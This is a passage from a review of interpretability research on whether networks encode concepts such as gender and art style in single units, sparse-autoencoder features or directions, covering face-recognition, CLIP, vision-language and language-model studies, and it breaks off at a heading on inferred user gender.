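P is the share of pictures that have the label among those that activate the feature, and R is the share of pictures that activate the feature among those that have the label. To allow for feature splitting, the researchers also searched for groups of up to three features that matched a label together, and these groups consistently did better than the best single feature. When they allowed up to 20 features in one of the autoencoders, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer. Many concepts therefore involved several features but not the whole list.

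A match can still rest on a correlate, so Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in one respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, with changes such as a solid breast pattern becoming spotted, and 2,534 COCO pairs in which an object disappears. For each pair they checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected:

score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

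Each Δ is the average change in whether any of the matched features is active. If the edits switched on the "spotted" features in 60% of pairs and switched off the "solid" ones in 50%, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The edits were imperfect, and when the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check, they rejected about one in ten.

Trained autoencoders did clearly better than untrained ones, which scored close to zero on the edited pairs. This is stronger evidence than a convincing set of top-activating pictures. But the untrained autoencoders still received activations from a trained CLIP or DINOv2, so the comparison cannot separate what those networks learned from what even an untrained network would pass on.

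The edits also showed that some matches with human labels were misleading. With TopK autoencoders on birds, longer lists improved the match, but the response to edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. All the autoencoders matched the labels much worse than linear probes on the original activations did, so the sparse features captured only part of the information. Neither collection has labels for gender or artistic style, and COCO's only human category is "person".

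There is little agreement on how to judge a sparse feature without human labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on three image networks and three sets of pictures. All 27 autoencoders captured at least 89% of the variance. To score a feature, the researchers cut each picture into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. They then used a language model to infer the feature's concept from the captions and predict the feature's activation on squares from other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

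This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, and most of those did not correlate strongly with one another. In a small survey, people's scores for two features had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may also result from poor captions. The captioning model had to describe textures, shapes and colours in a close-up, so the method would probably miss a feature for gender or for the style of a whole canvas.

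In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise the related objection that scoring a feature through a one-sentence description mixes up the quality of the description with that of the feature. Chanin audited a widely used set of benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends dropping two of them.

### Simple probes and the defenders' reply

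If sparse features correspond to a network's concepts, probes built on them should work well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on the language model Gemma-2-9B using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a front-page headline. For each task they picked the method that did best on a validation set, with and without sparse-feature probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, sparse-feature probes did best in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They also gave no average improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often generalised worse than ordinary probes when the kind of text changed.

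*Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, replies that such tests start from concepts people already know. It argues that the method is most useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected one that biases a model's output. This is a fair answer to the comparison with probes, which need labels to find a concept, but a weaker answer to the random baselines, because someone looking for unknown concepts has no labels to help them spot a meaningless feature. A discovered feature is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to check once someone has collected labels for it.

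Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoders steer language models. *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple methods steer them better, while a later paper, mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*, argues that sparse autoencoders can do better.

### Testing a "woman" or "Impressionism" feature

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on an image network has a feature whose strongest examples all show women, or are all Impressionist paintings. To rule out a lucky match, a researcher should pick the best feature for the same label from an autoencoder with the same number of random directions, then compare the two features on new pictures. To show that the network learned the concept, the feature must also beat the best one from an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the network. Finally, retraining the autoencoder from other seeds should produce a closely matching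 feature. If it doesn't, the direction is specific to one run of the autoencoder, even if the network does contain the information.

Researchers can then use edited pictures to test a feature's label, as they can for a probe's direction. A "woman" feature should respond to perceived gender, not hair length, and an "Impressionism" feature should respond to Impressionist brushwork in any scene but not to photographs of riverbanks. To show that the network also uses the concept, researchers need an ablation in which switching off the feature changes the network's answers more than switching off other features of similar size and frequency.

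A search of the autoencoder's features can miss a concept that the network represents, because those features depend on the pictures used to train the autoencoder. Olson and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, and trained classifiers to name objects from either DINOv2's activations or the sparse codes. The codes did slightly better on new photographs, but on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, accuracy was 66.3% with the codes and 75.2% with the activations. The codes evidently omit some information that helps to identify objects in art, so a search for style needs an autoencoder trained on paintings.

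## Gender in a face-recognition network and in a network trained on captions

A face-recognition network learns from labels that never include gender, while CLIP learns from captions that often do. The best-known studies of the two kinds of network reached nearly opposite conclusions about single units.

### A network trained only to tell people apart

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) examined a 101-layer network trained to identify 58,020 people from about 5.7 million images. After training such a network, engineers remove the last layer, because it only names people from the training set. They use the activations of the layer before it, which has 512 units in this network, as a description of the face. Two photographs with similar descriptions probably show the same person, even if that person was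 not in the training set.

The researchers ran 22,357 images of 3,531 people through the network. To test whether gender was decodable, they trained a linear classifier on the images of all but 300 people, tested it on those 300, and repeated this with other groups until they had tested it on everyone. The classifier was right for 91.1% of the images, whereas always answering "male" would have been right for about 57%. It could not have succeeded by memorising faces, because each test used new people. But the researchers did not report the same test on an untrained network, so part of the accuracy may come from cues such as hair that a network with random weights would also preserve.

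They then calculated how much of the variance in each unit's activation gender explains, and did the same for identity and viewpoint (the angle of the face to the camera):

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a significant relation | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Variance explained, average unit | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Variance explained, highest unit | 76.1% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

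Every unit carries a lot of information about identity. With only 16 units chosen at random, the network scored 0.95 at telling whether two images showed the same person, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result would score 1. With two units it scored 0.72. Classifying gender took many more units, and accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed them.

The 71.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the significance test is easy to pass. With over 22,000 images, gender needs to explain only about 0.07% of a unit's variance for the unit to count as significant. The test also treats the images as independent, although each person appears in about six of them on average. Even an arbitrary division of the people into two groups would therefore make some units "significant", though probably far fewer than 71.5%.

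### Why the maximum matters more than the average

An average of 0.45% does not by itself show that gender is distributed across units. If gender explained all of the variance in one of the 512 units and none in the other 511, the average would be 1/512, or about 0.2%. The average would be the same if the network spread gender evenly over 512 uncorrelated units, because gender would then explain 1/512 of the variance in each.

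The maximum does distinguish these cases, since it would be 100% in the first and 0.2% in the second. Parde and colleagues found a maximum of 4.1%, so no unit in this layer is close to being a dedicated gender detector. If the activations for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, the best unit alone would classify gender correctly about 58% of the time and an average unit about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

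The units also carry overlapping information about gender. The percentages of variance that gender explains in each unit add up to about 230% over all 512 units (512 × 0.45%). If the units were uncorrelated, this total could not exceed 100%. The correlations between units were small, with 95% of them below 0.17 in absolute value, but they add up across 512 units.

### Gender as a direction in the face description

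Gender was easier to find in combinations of units. Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The 512 units give 512 components, each a weighted combination of all the units.

Gender mattered most in two ranges of components, roughly 2 to 10 and 164 to 202. Classifiers trained on 30 neighbouring components at a time also predicted gender best when the components came from these ranges. The single direction that best separated women from men lay mostly along components 150 to 200. Identity was concentrated in about the first 150 components, and viewpoint beyond the 200th. Each individual unit, however, was about equally aligned with components of all three kinds, so its activation mixes identity, gender and viewpoint.

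Parde and colleagues conclude that single units in this layer are arbitrary axes, and that directions in the whole space carry meaning. They warn that a neuroscientist who recorded from these units one at a time would find many that seemed tuned to particular people and none that seemed tuned to gender, even though gender can be predicted well from the layer as a whole.

A difference in the kind of layer studied may explain why this result seems to conflict with the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, in which single units matched concepts better than random mixtures did. Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer, where each unit replaces negative sums with zero. Because this step acts on each unit separately, concepts may come to line up with units. Face recognition compares whole descriptions, usually by the angle between two vectors. Rotating the layer leaves every angle unchanged,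 so little in training favours one set of axes over another in the final description.

### Gender in earlier layers and other face networks

If this explanation is right, a face network might have gender units further down. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) looked for them in every convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained to identify faces, and repeated the search in six training runs. They used the 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, including "Male". For each attribute, they ranked the activations in a layer by how much they helped to predict it, then trained simple classifiers on the highest-ranked ones. They use "neuron" to mean a filter's activation at a single position in the picture, which is narrower than a unit as defined earlier.

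| What the classifier received | "Male" | Average over 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Best filter at one position | 96.2% | 77.4% |
| Best filter at all positions | 96.4% | 79.5% |
| Best whole layer | 97.7% | 83.1% |
| For comparison: a network trained on the attributes | 98.2% | 90.2% |

One activation from a network that never received a gender label predicted the label almost as well as a network trained to do so. Diniz and Schwartz chose the best activations on one set of photographs and tested them on another, so the 96.2% is not simply the result of picking whichever activation scored highest by chance. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, gender would explain roughly three-quarters of the variance in such an activation, compared with 4.1% for the best unit in the face description.

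The depth of the layer probably accounts for much of this difference. In the middle layers, the eight best activations predicted most attributes about as well as the whole layer did, but in the last layers they did much worse. Diniz and Schwartz suspect that units in the last layers become specialised for identification, which would spread information about an attribute over many of them. Parde and colleagues' result therefore applies to the last layers of a face network, and earlier layers may represent gender in far fewer units.

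The two studies also used different networks and photographs, and a collection of celebrity photographs may make gender unusually easy to see. An activation at a fixed position could respond to lipstick or a hairline instead of gender. The best single activation for "wearing lipstick" reached 89.6%. Diniz and Schwartz did not switch off the gender activations to see whether recognition suffered. They did find that a unit can reveal an attribute through a low activation. Some of the best activations for eyeglasses were low when a person wore them, so a search through only the images that activated those units most would not have linked them to eyeglasses.

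Gender also affects how face networks arrange people relative to one another. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) examined five face-recognition networks using photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA. Two-dimensional maps of the descriptions from two of the networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, showed women and men in clearly separate regions. The researchers call this organisation emergent because training pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes different people apart, but does not specify which people should be near each other.

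Such maps distort distances, so Leroy and colleagues also compared the original distances, using no more than one photograph per person in each group. For most of the 40 attributes, distances between people with the same value differed from distances between people with different values. Attributes that stay constant across a person's photographs tended to have larger effects, which fits the idea that gender is prominent in these networks because it helps to identify people. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can also predict gender from the descriptions produced by networks that identify people by their bodies.

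There is less evidence on how much face recognition depends on gender. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (*SCOUT*, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on the descriptions from four face-recognition networks. They used CLIP and short text prompts to sort photographs by whether they fit a concept, then looked for features active mainly on those that fit. To test a feature, they added its direction to a face's description, used a separate network to generate an image of the face from the result, and assessed the image using CLIP with different prompts. For example, strengthening a "bald" feature made the generated faces look balder for all four networks.

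Todorov and colleagues report detailed results for baldness, smiling, eyeglasses and East Asian appearance, but not for gender. They also pushed descriptions strongly along each of the 8,192 directions. The most harmful direction raised the share of same-person pairs that a network failed to match by only half a percentage point. If one of these directions represented gender, pushing along it barely affected recognition. However, the test was easy, since the networks had failed on at most 0.33% of pairs beforehand, and it changed the descriptions along each direction without removing that direction.

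### Units for gender and art styles in CLIP

CLIP has an image part and a text part, trained together to represent matching pictures and captions similarly. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied units in the last convolutional layer of the image part, across four versions of the model. They looked at the pictures that activated each unit most, artificial pictures optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when printed as images. They chose each label after seeing hundreds of examples, and sorted a selection of units into families by hand.

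Goh and colleagues describe some units as detecting gender, meaning that each responds both to people who present as a particular gender and to concepts associated with it. These units belong to a family for personal traits, which also includes units that respond to age or to features such as moustaches. Units in a separate family, for art styles, detect how an image was drawn, rendered or photographed.

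The researchers do not report how accurately any gender unit separates women from men or any style unit separates one style from another. In their broadest check, they sampled 50 units and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% impossible to interpret. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable units could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. These judgments concern the layer in general, so they are little help in assessing whether a particular gender or style label is right.

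Goh and colleagues measured a few other units much more carefully. For one that they named after Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories. Over 90% of the images that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to his associates, such as Mike Pence, and its activation fell below zero for Martin Luther King Jr. and for rainbow flags. These measurements show what a strong activation means, but not how many pictures of Trump fail to produce one.

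Units like this one behave more like topic detectors than object detectors. A Spider-Man unit responds to the costumed hero, drawings of him, real spiders and the printed word "spider". A gender unit that worked the same way might respond to a woman's face, the printed word "mother" and an object associated with women in a picture with no people. It would represent a wider concept than the perceived gender that CelebA's labels record.

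Strong and moderate activations can also have different causes. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for a unit they associate with East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. But moderate activations, which are far more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. If gender units behave similarly, a label based on their top images could misdescribe how they respond to ordinary portraits.

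For emotions, Goh and colleagues also tested how changing a unit's activation affects CLIP's output. They took the unit that contributed most to CLIP's match with a phrase such as "I feel jealous", artificially raised its activation on a blank image, and confirmed that the match improved. They report no such test for gender or art styles.

Later work makes it less likely that each CLIP unit has one meaning. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured how units affect the output through later layers. Each unit's effect lay roughly along one direction, which they described as a weighted sum of phrases. One unit's phrases included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its pictures showed both boats and cars. They needed 128 phrases per unit to come close to the model's original accuracy.

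A description built from many phrases tends to suggest several meanings, but the mixed pictures support the same conclusion. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of ImageNet pictures. A unit that tracked the gender of everyone in view would probably affect more of them, although ImageNet is not mainly portraits. The researchers also point out that many units encode the same concept, which limits what they can learn by switching off a single unit. However, they studied a transformer version of CLIP, and mostly layers before the last, so their results do not directly test the gender units that Goh and colleagues found.

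### Why the two studies disagree

Training probably explains part of the difference. CLIP has to get the gender right to match a photograph with "a woman reading" instead of "a man reading", so getting it wrong directly increases its training error. For a face network, gender is only one of many clues to identity, all of which share 512 units. Goh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text part learns abstract topics, as language models generally do, and that its image part develops visual counterparts to match them.

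The difference in methods may explain just as much. Parde and colleagues measured every unit in a layer on one scale, while Goh and colleagues picked striking examples from a layer with thousands of units, so the same unit could look very different in the two studies. Suppose a collection of images shows equal numbers of women and men, and a unit's activation is 1 for 8% of the women, perhaps those in wedding dresses, and 0 for everyone else. All its top images would show women, so an observer might call it a gender unit. Yet gender would explain only about 4% of its variance, roughly the highest value in the face network.

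The low maximum in the face network therefore rules out a unit that separates women from men in general, but not one that responds to a particular group of women. Similarly, a CLIP unit's top images do not show that it responds to most women. To compare the networks fairly, researchers would have to measure how much variance gender explains in every unit of each network, using the same portraits. They would also have to compare similar layers, since the CLIP units come from a convolutional layer and the face units from the final description.

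### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many newer vision-language models write text about a picture, whereas CLIP only scores how well a caption fits. They convert patches of the picture into vectors and pass these through a language model together with the user's question. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) examined four such open models: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and InternVL2.5.

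When gender was visible, a linear probe identified it from the patch vectors with 97% accuracy in an early layer and 94.5% in a middle one. The researchers were more interested in pictures that do not reveal gender, so they used an image generator to make 60 pictures of a faceless or obscured figure for each of 15 occupations, and a person discarded any with visible signs of gender. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the figure was doing. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four usually answered "male", even for many occupations held mostly by women. In the United States, 92% of hairdressers are women, but the models answered "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdresser pictures.

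To see whether the models' internal activations leaned the same way, Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared each patch vector with the model's own vectors for 21 female words, such as "mother", and 21 male ones. If v is the patch vector after conversion to the same space as the words, its score is

score(v) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ

where the sum runs over the k = 20 nearest words, and gᵢ is 1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the nearest words are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. To score a whole picture, the researchers averaged the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. Shuffling the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal.

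The scores for construction workers and firefighters leaned male from the early layers to the last. The scores for nurses and make-up artists leaned female throughout, though less so near the last layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, while the models mostly answered "male". The late fall also appeared, more mildly, in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training did not create the fall.

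Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the fall as suppression of the female signal. The signal may instead fade from the picture patches because the model no longer needs it there. These models produce their answer at the end of the text, and activations at the patches in the last layer cannot affect that answer. The scores also depend on the method for converting patch vectors into the space of the words, and the researchers did not test how much a different method would change the pattern.

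Their interventions are better evidence that the models use the middle-layer signal. In Qwen2-VL, they removed a gender direction from the patch vectors at layer 16 and left the text unchanged. Of 20 pictures per occupation, the number the model called female fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, from 12 to 8 for preschool teachers, from 10 to 8 for librarians and from 9 to 6 for pilots. The samples are small, and the researchers report no comparison with removing a random direction.

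They did include that control when they added a direction instead. They computed the average difference between the activations for visibly female and visibly male people, and added it to the patch vectors for 30 ambiguous pictures from each of three occupations. As they increased its strength in the middle layers, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL and reached about 97% in LLaVA. A random direction of the same size changed the answers by only a few percentage points. This goes further than the earlier apron result, which measured only how sensitive a classifier's score was to a gender direction, because the intervention changed the models' answers.

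The direction's meaning is less certain. Changing only the colour of a construction worker's hat to pink reduced the male score by about half. The female score for nurses was more than twice as high with pink scrubs as with blue ones. The score therefore reflects cultural associations as well as visible gender, much as Goh and colleagues describe for CLIP's gender units. The steering direction came from pictures of visibly female and male people, so it too could include clothing and colour if these differed between the two groups.

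## Gender in language models

A single sentence can involve three kinds of gender. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot in French, "Mon frère a cassé la chaise" ("My brother broke the chair"). *Chaise* is grammatically feminine, the brother is male, and the user is a woman. The model has to track the gender of *chaise* to make adjectives agree with it, and the brother's gender to call him *il* ("he"). The user's gender matters only in some replies, such as those that describe her with an adjective. A network could store these facts in different ways, so a unit or direction that represents one may not represent the others.

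### The gender direction in word vectors

The best-known gender direction comes from word vectors, which are older and simpler than today's language models. A program learns one list of numbers, or vector, for each word from the words that tend to occur near it, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers learned from Google News articles. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

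A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender, partly because words have other uses, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. From each word's vector they subtracted the average of its pair, which leaves half the difference between the two words:

she − (she + he)/2 = (she − he)/2

They then used principal component analysis to find the direction g along which these remainders vary most. This direction explained most of the variance, far more than the top direction did for random vectors.

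The gender score of a word w is w · g, which is the cosine of the angle between w and g if both have length 1. The average absolute score for 327 occupations was 0.08. A random direction in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so gender measured this way is a small part of a typical occupation's vector. The scores still reflect stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the occupations' positions along the she–he direction alone and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each job is.

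The ten differences were not parallel, so g is a compromise between them. The researchers tested each pair by classifying words according to which member of the pair was closer. For words that people consider gendered by definition, such as "waitress", she–he was right 92% of the time and Mary–John 75%. For words with a stereotypical gender, such as "sewing", the two pairs did about equally well (89% and 87%).

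To remove gender from a word that should be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted its component along g and rescaled the rest to length 1. This gives "nurse" a gender score of exactly zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender information was gone. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and picked the 1,000 others with the most extreme original scores, half female and half male. A clustering algorithm sorted these into two groups without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on a second method, which trains vectors to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate.

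| Removal method | Test | Ordinary vectors | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the direction | Clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Delete the direction | Classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Drop one coordinate | Clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| Drop one coordinate | Classifier | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would score 50%. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

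For example, suppose that word vectors also vary along a direction t, perpendicular to g, that runs from sport to home life. If "sewing" is at 0.3 on g and 0.5 on t, and "football" is at −0.3 and −0.5, deleting g leaves them at 0.5 and −0.5 on t, which still separates them. The clustering result suggests something similar. The algorithm divides the words with a flat boundary, so at least one other direction must separate them.

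The information that remains may not be about gender itself. The most extreme female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male ones included "training camp" and "journeyman", so a classifier could succeed by recognising a word's topic. Even so, if deleting one gender direction leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the model may still be using gender information from other directions. This is why Elazar and colleagues' erasure method keeps deleting directions until no linear probe can detect the property.

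### Grammatical gender

Translation gives a network a reason to represent grammatical gender, since a Spanish adjective must agree with its noun. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for units in such networks without starting from a list of concepts. (The *Network Dissection* work was by David Bau.) They trained 18 networks with 500 units per layer: three each for translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three that only copied English sentences. Each of the three had different training text. The researchers guessed that important units would recur across networks, so they ranked each unit by its strongest correlation with any unit in another network:

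MaxCorr(xᵢ) = max |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ)|

Here ρ is the correlation between the two units' activations over the same words, and the maximum is over every unit j in every other network. Switching off the 50 highest-ranked units in an English–Spanish network lowered its BLEU score, which compares its translations with human ones, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked units.

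One unit in an English–Arabic network tended to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its closest matches in the three French networks had absolute correlations with it of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03 in the three copying networks. This fits the idea that the task determines which concepts emerge, because a network can copy "held" without representing its tense.

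To test whether such units affect the output, Anthony Bau and colleagues looked for the units that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its gender. They then set those units to a value based on their average activations for the two genders, and checked whether the translated word changed. The best results for English–Spanish translation were:

| Change attempted | Units adjusted | Success rate |
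|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Adjusting more than five units did not help with gender. The researchers suspect that number and gender are more distributed across units than tense. Spanish grammar may also explain part of the difficulty with gender. Nearly every verb has both a past and a present form, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the network can change the gender only by finding a different noun. In one successful case, it changed its translation of "the interested parties" from the feminine *las partes* to the masculine *los partidos*. Many nouns have no such alternative, so even a perfect gender unit would often fail this test. This does not explain the difficulty with number, since most nouns have a singular and a plural.

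Agreement is a fairer test, because the noun stays the same and only the form of another word has to match it. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight LSTMs to predict the next word in French Wikipedia. An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward in an internal state. They switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn and tested agreement in sentences such as *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where the adjective must match the feminine *robe*, not the masculine *sac*.

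Each network had between one and five critical units. Removing one lowered accuracy by more than 40% in some sentences with a distracting noun. In three of the networks, a single unit mattered for gender agreement with both singular and plural nouns. The size of the drop is more impressive than the number of critical units, because Sukumaran and colleagues highlighted units whose effect was more than three standard deviations below average. If the effects followed a bell curve, one or two units in 1,300 would pass that threshold by chance in every test.

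Removing gender units badly impaired agreement with feminine nouns but left agreement with masculine nouns mostly intact. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the networks' default and that only feminine requires an explicit signal. If so, a search for a "masculine unit" could fail even in a network that handles masculine nouns well.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry for number in Pythia-70M, a small transformer. Removing the sparse features for plural nouns made the model produce singular verbs, while the features for singular nouns were less effective. The result concerns English number, not gender, but it shows that this kind of default can also arise in a transformer.

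Larger models appear to share some gender features across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained a linear probe for each language and grammatical concept, then listed the 32 features that most influenced the probe's answer. One feature was on the gender list for all 15 languages that mark gender.

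*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, points out that a model may produce correct grammar from abstract rules or from memorised patterns. A feature shared by 15 languages is some evidence for a general representation, since the languages use different words. But English marks gender almost only in pronouns such as "he" and "she", which usually refer to people, so a feature shared with English could mix grammatical gender with a person's gender.

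The features for gender also overlap with those for other concepts. Masculine gender and singular number had 40.6% of their shared features in common, compared with an average overlap of 13.9% between concepts. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed all features that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama-3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. These averages cover several grammatical concepts and measure the probes' performance, not the model's own output. Steering with these features did change grammatical properties in translations, but that does not show that the model normally depends on them.

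Researchers can also look for grammatical gender by computing a direction for it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for the gender of people. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) finds such directions in Spanish and French, using vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. According to the paper, these directions may reflect the two-gender system that the languages share. The paper also examined only the final layer, although earlier work suggests that the representation of gender changes from layer to layer.

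### The gender of people in a text

The gender of a person mentioned in a text is often easy to decode because a pronoun reveals it. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer compared linear classifiers with small neural networks, which can also learn curved boundaries. They tested 11 families of language model on eight collections of text labelled for attributes such as gender, ethnicity or dialect. If a model represented an attribute nonlinearly, the small neural networks should have done better.

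Overall, the linear classifiers did very slightly better than the neural networks. On a collection of short biographies, with binary gender labels based on the pronouns in them, the linear classifiers scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for every model family, where 1 is perfect, and the neural networks did no better. On a collection of hateful posts, where the task was to identify which group a post targeted, the linear classifiers scored only 0.08 to 0.31. On the largest collection, the neural networks did better for most model families, so the models may not represent some sensitive attributes in a fully linear way.

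A classifier can get the near-perfect gender result by detecting "he" and "she", so the result is weaker evidence for an abstract concept of gender than it looks. It is also consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that more than one direction can be used to classify gender, because a linear classifier needs only one.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) searches Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for single units that respond clearly more to one category of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than to the other two. It selects units by combining three measures: the difference in average activation relative to the spread, the difference in how often the unit is active, and the proportional difference in average activation.

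The sentences came from two collections. In InclusiveGender, which a language model wrote for the study, each sentence contains one term such as "businesswoman" and at least one matching pronoun. GCGender is about a sixth of the size and describes people with stereotypically gendered adjectives. The location of the units depended on both the model and the collection:

| Model and collection | Layers 0–5 | Layers 6–15 | Layers 16–25 | Layer 26 onwards |
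|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |

You et al. conclude that the models handle gender mainly in their early layers, where they pick up cues such as pronouns and job titles. Many of the units may therefore detect words such as "she" or "actress" rather than represent the gender of the person a whole passage describes. With the smaller collection, the search found very few units in Llama 3.1, so the 42.5% figure for its last layers may be based on only a handful of units.

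To test the units, the researchers asked each model to rewrite sentences in a given gender, once normally and once with the units for the other two genders switched off. They then counted gendered words as a share of all words. The largest change was a rise of 0.89 percentage points in feminine words for Llama 3.1. The rise for Qwen 2.5 on the same sentences was 0.17 points.

You and colleagues interpret the small changes as evidence of precise control, but they could also mean that the units hardly mattered. The direction of the effect also changed with the settings. In one test on GCGender, the share of feminine words rose by 0.07 points under the default settings, but fell by 0.10 points when the researchers required units to be active at least 10% of the time instead of 8%.

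Two human annotators rated 200 rewritten sentences. With the units switched off, the share with the requested gender rose from 85.4% to 99.0% for one annotator and from 86.9% to 94.4% for the other. Switching the units off therefore seems to have an effect that word counts largely miss. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units would show whether the improvement comes from these particular units.

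Researchers have also found sparse features for people's gender. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers. They ran 665 short phrases, such as "The girl" and "His wife", through the model and labelled each phrase for up to 11 themes. Of the 523 features that responded selectively, 121 matched "female" best and 74 matched "male" best.

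Most of these matches were poor. Average precision measures how consistently a feature ranks phrases with a theme above those without it, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It averaged about 0.30 for the female features and 0.31 for the male ones. The best male feature, in the sixth layer, reached 0.74 and had no second theme. Female features were more often associated with marriage or family as well, which Mahran and Simbeck tentatively link to the novels' female point of view.

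This differs from the French networks, where feminine was the gender with dedicated units. The results are compatible because one concerns nouns such as "dress" and the other characters in novels. But Mahran and Simbeck chose the best match among thousands of features without a random baseline, and they did not switch any features off. This line of work has therefore not yet established whether removing a sparse feature for a person's gender changes what a language model writes.

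### The gender a model infers for its user

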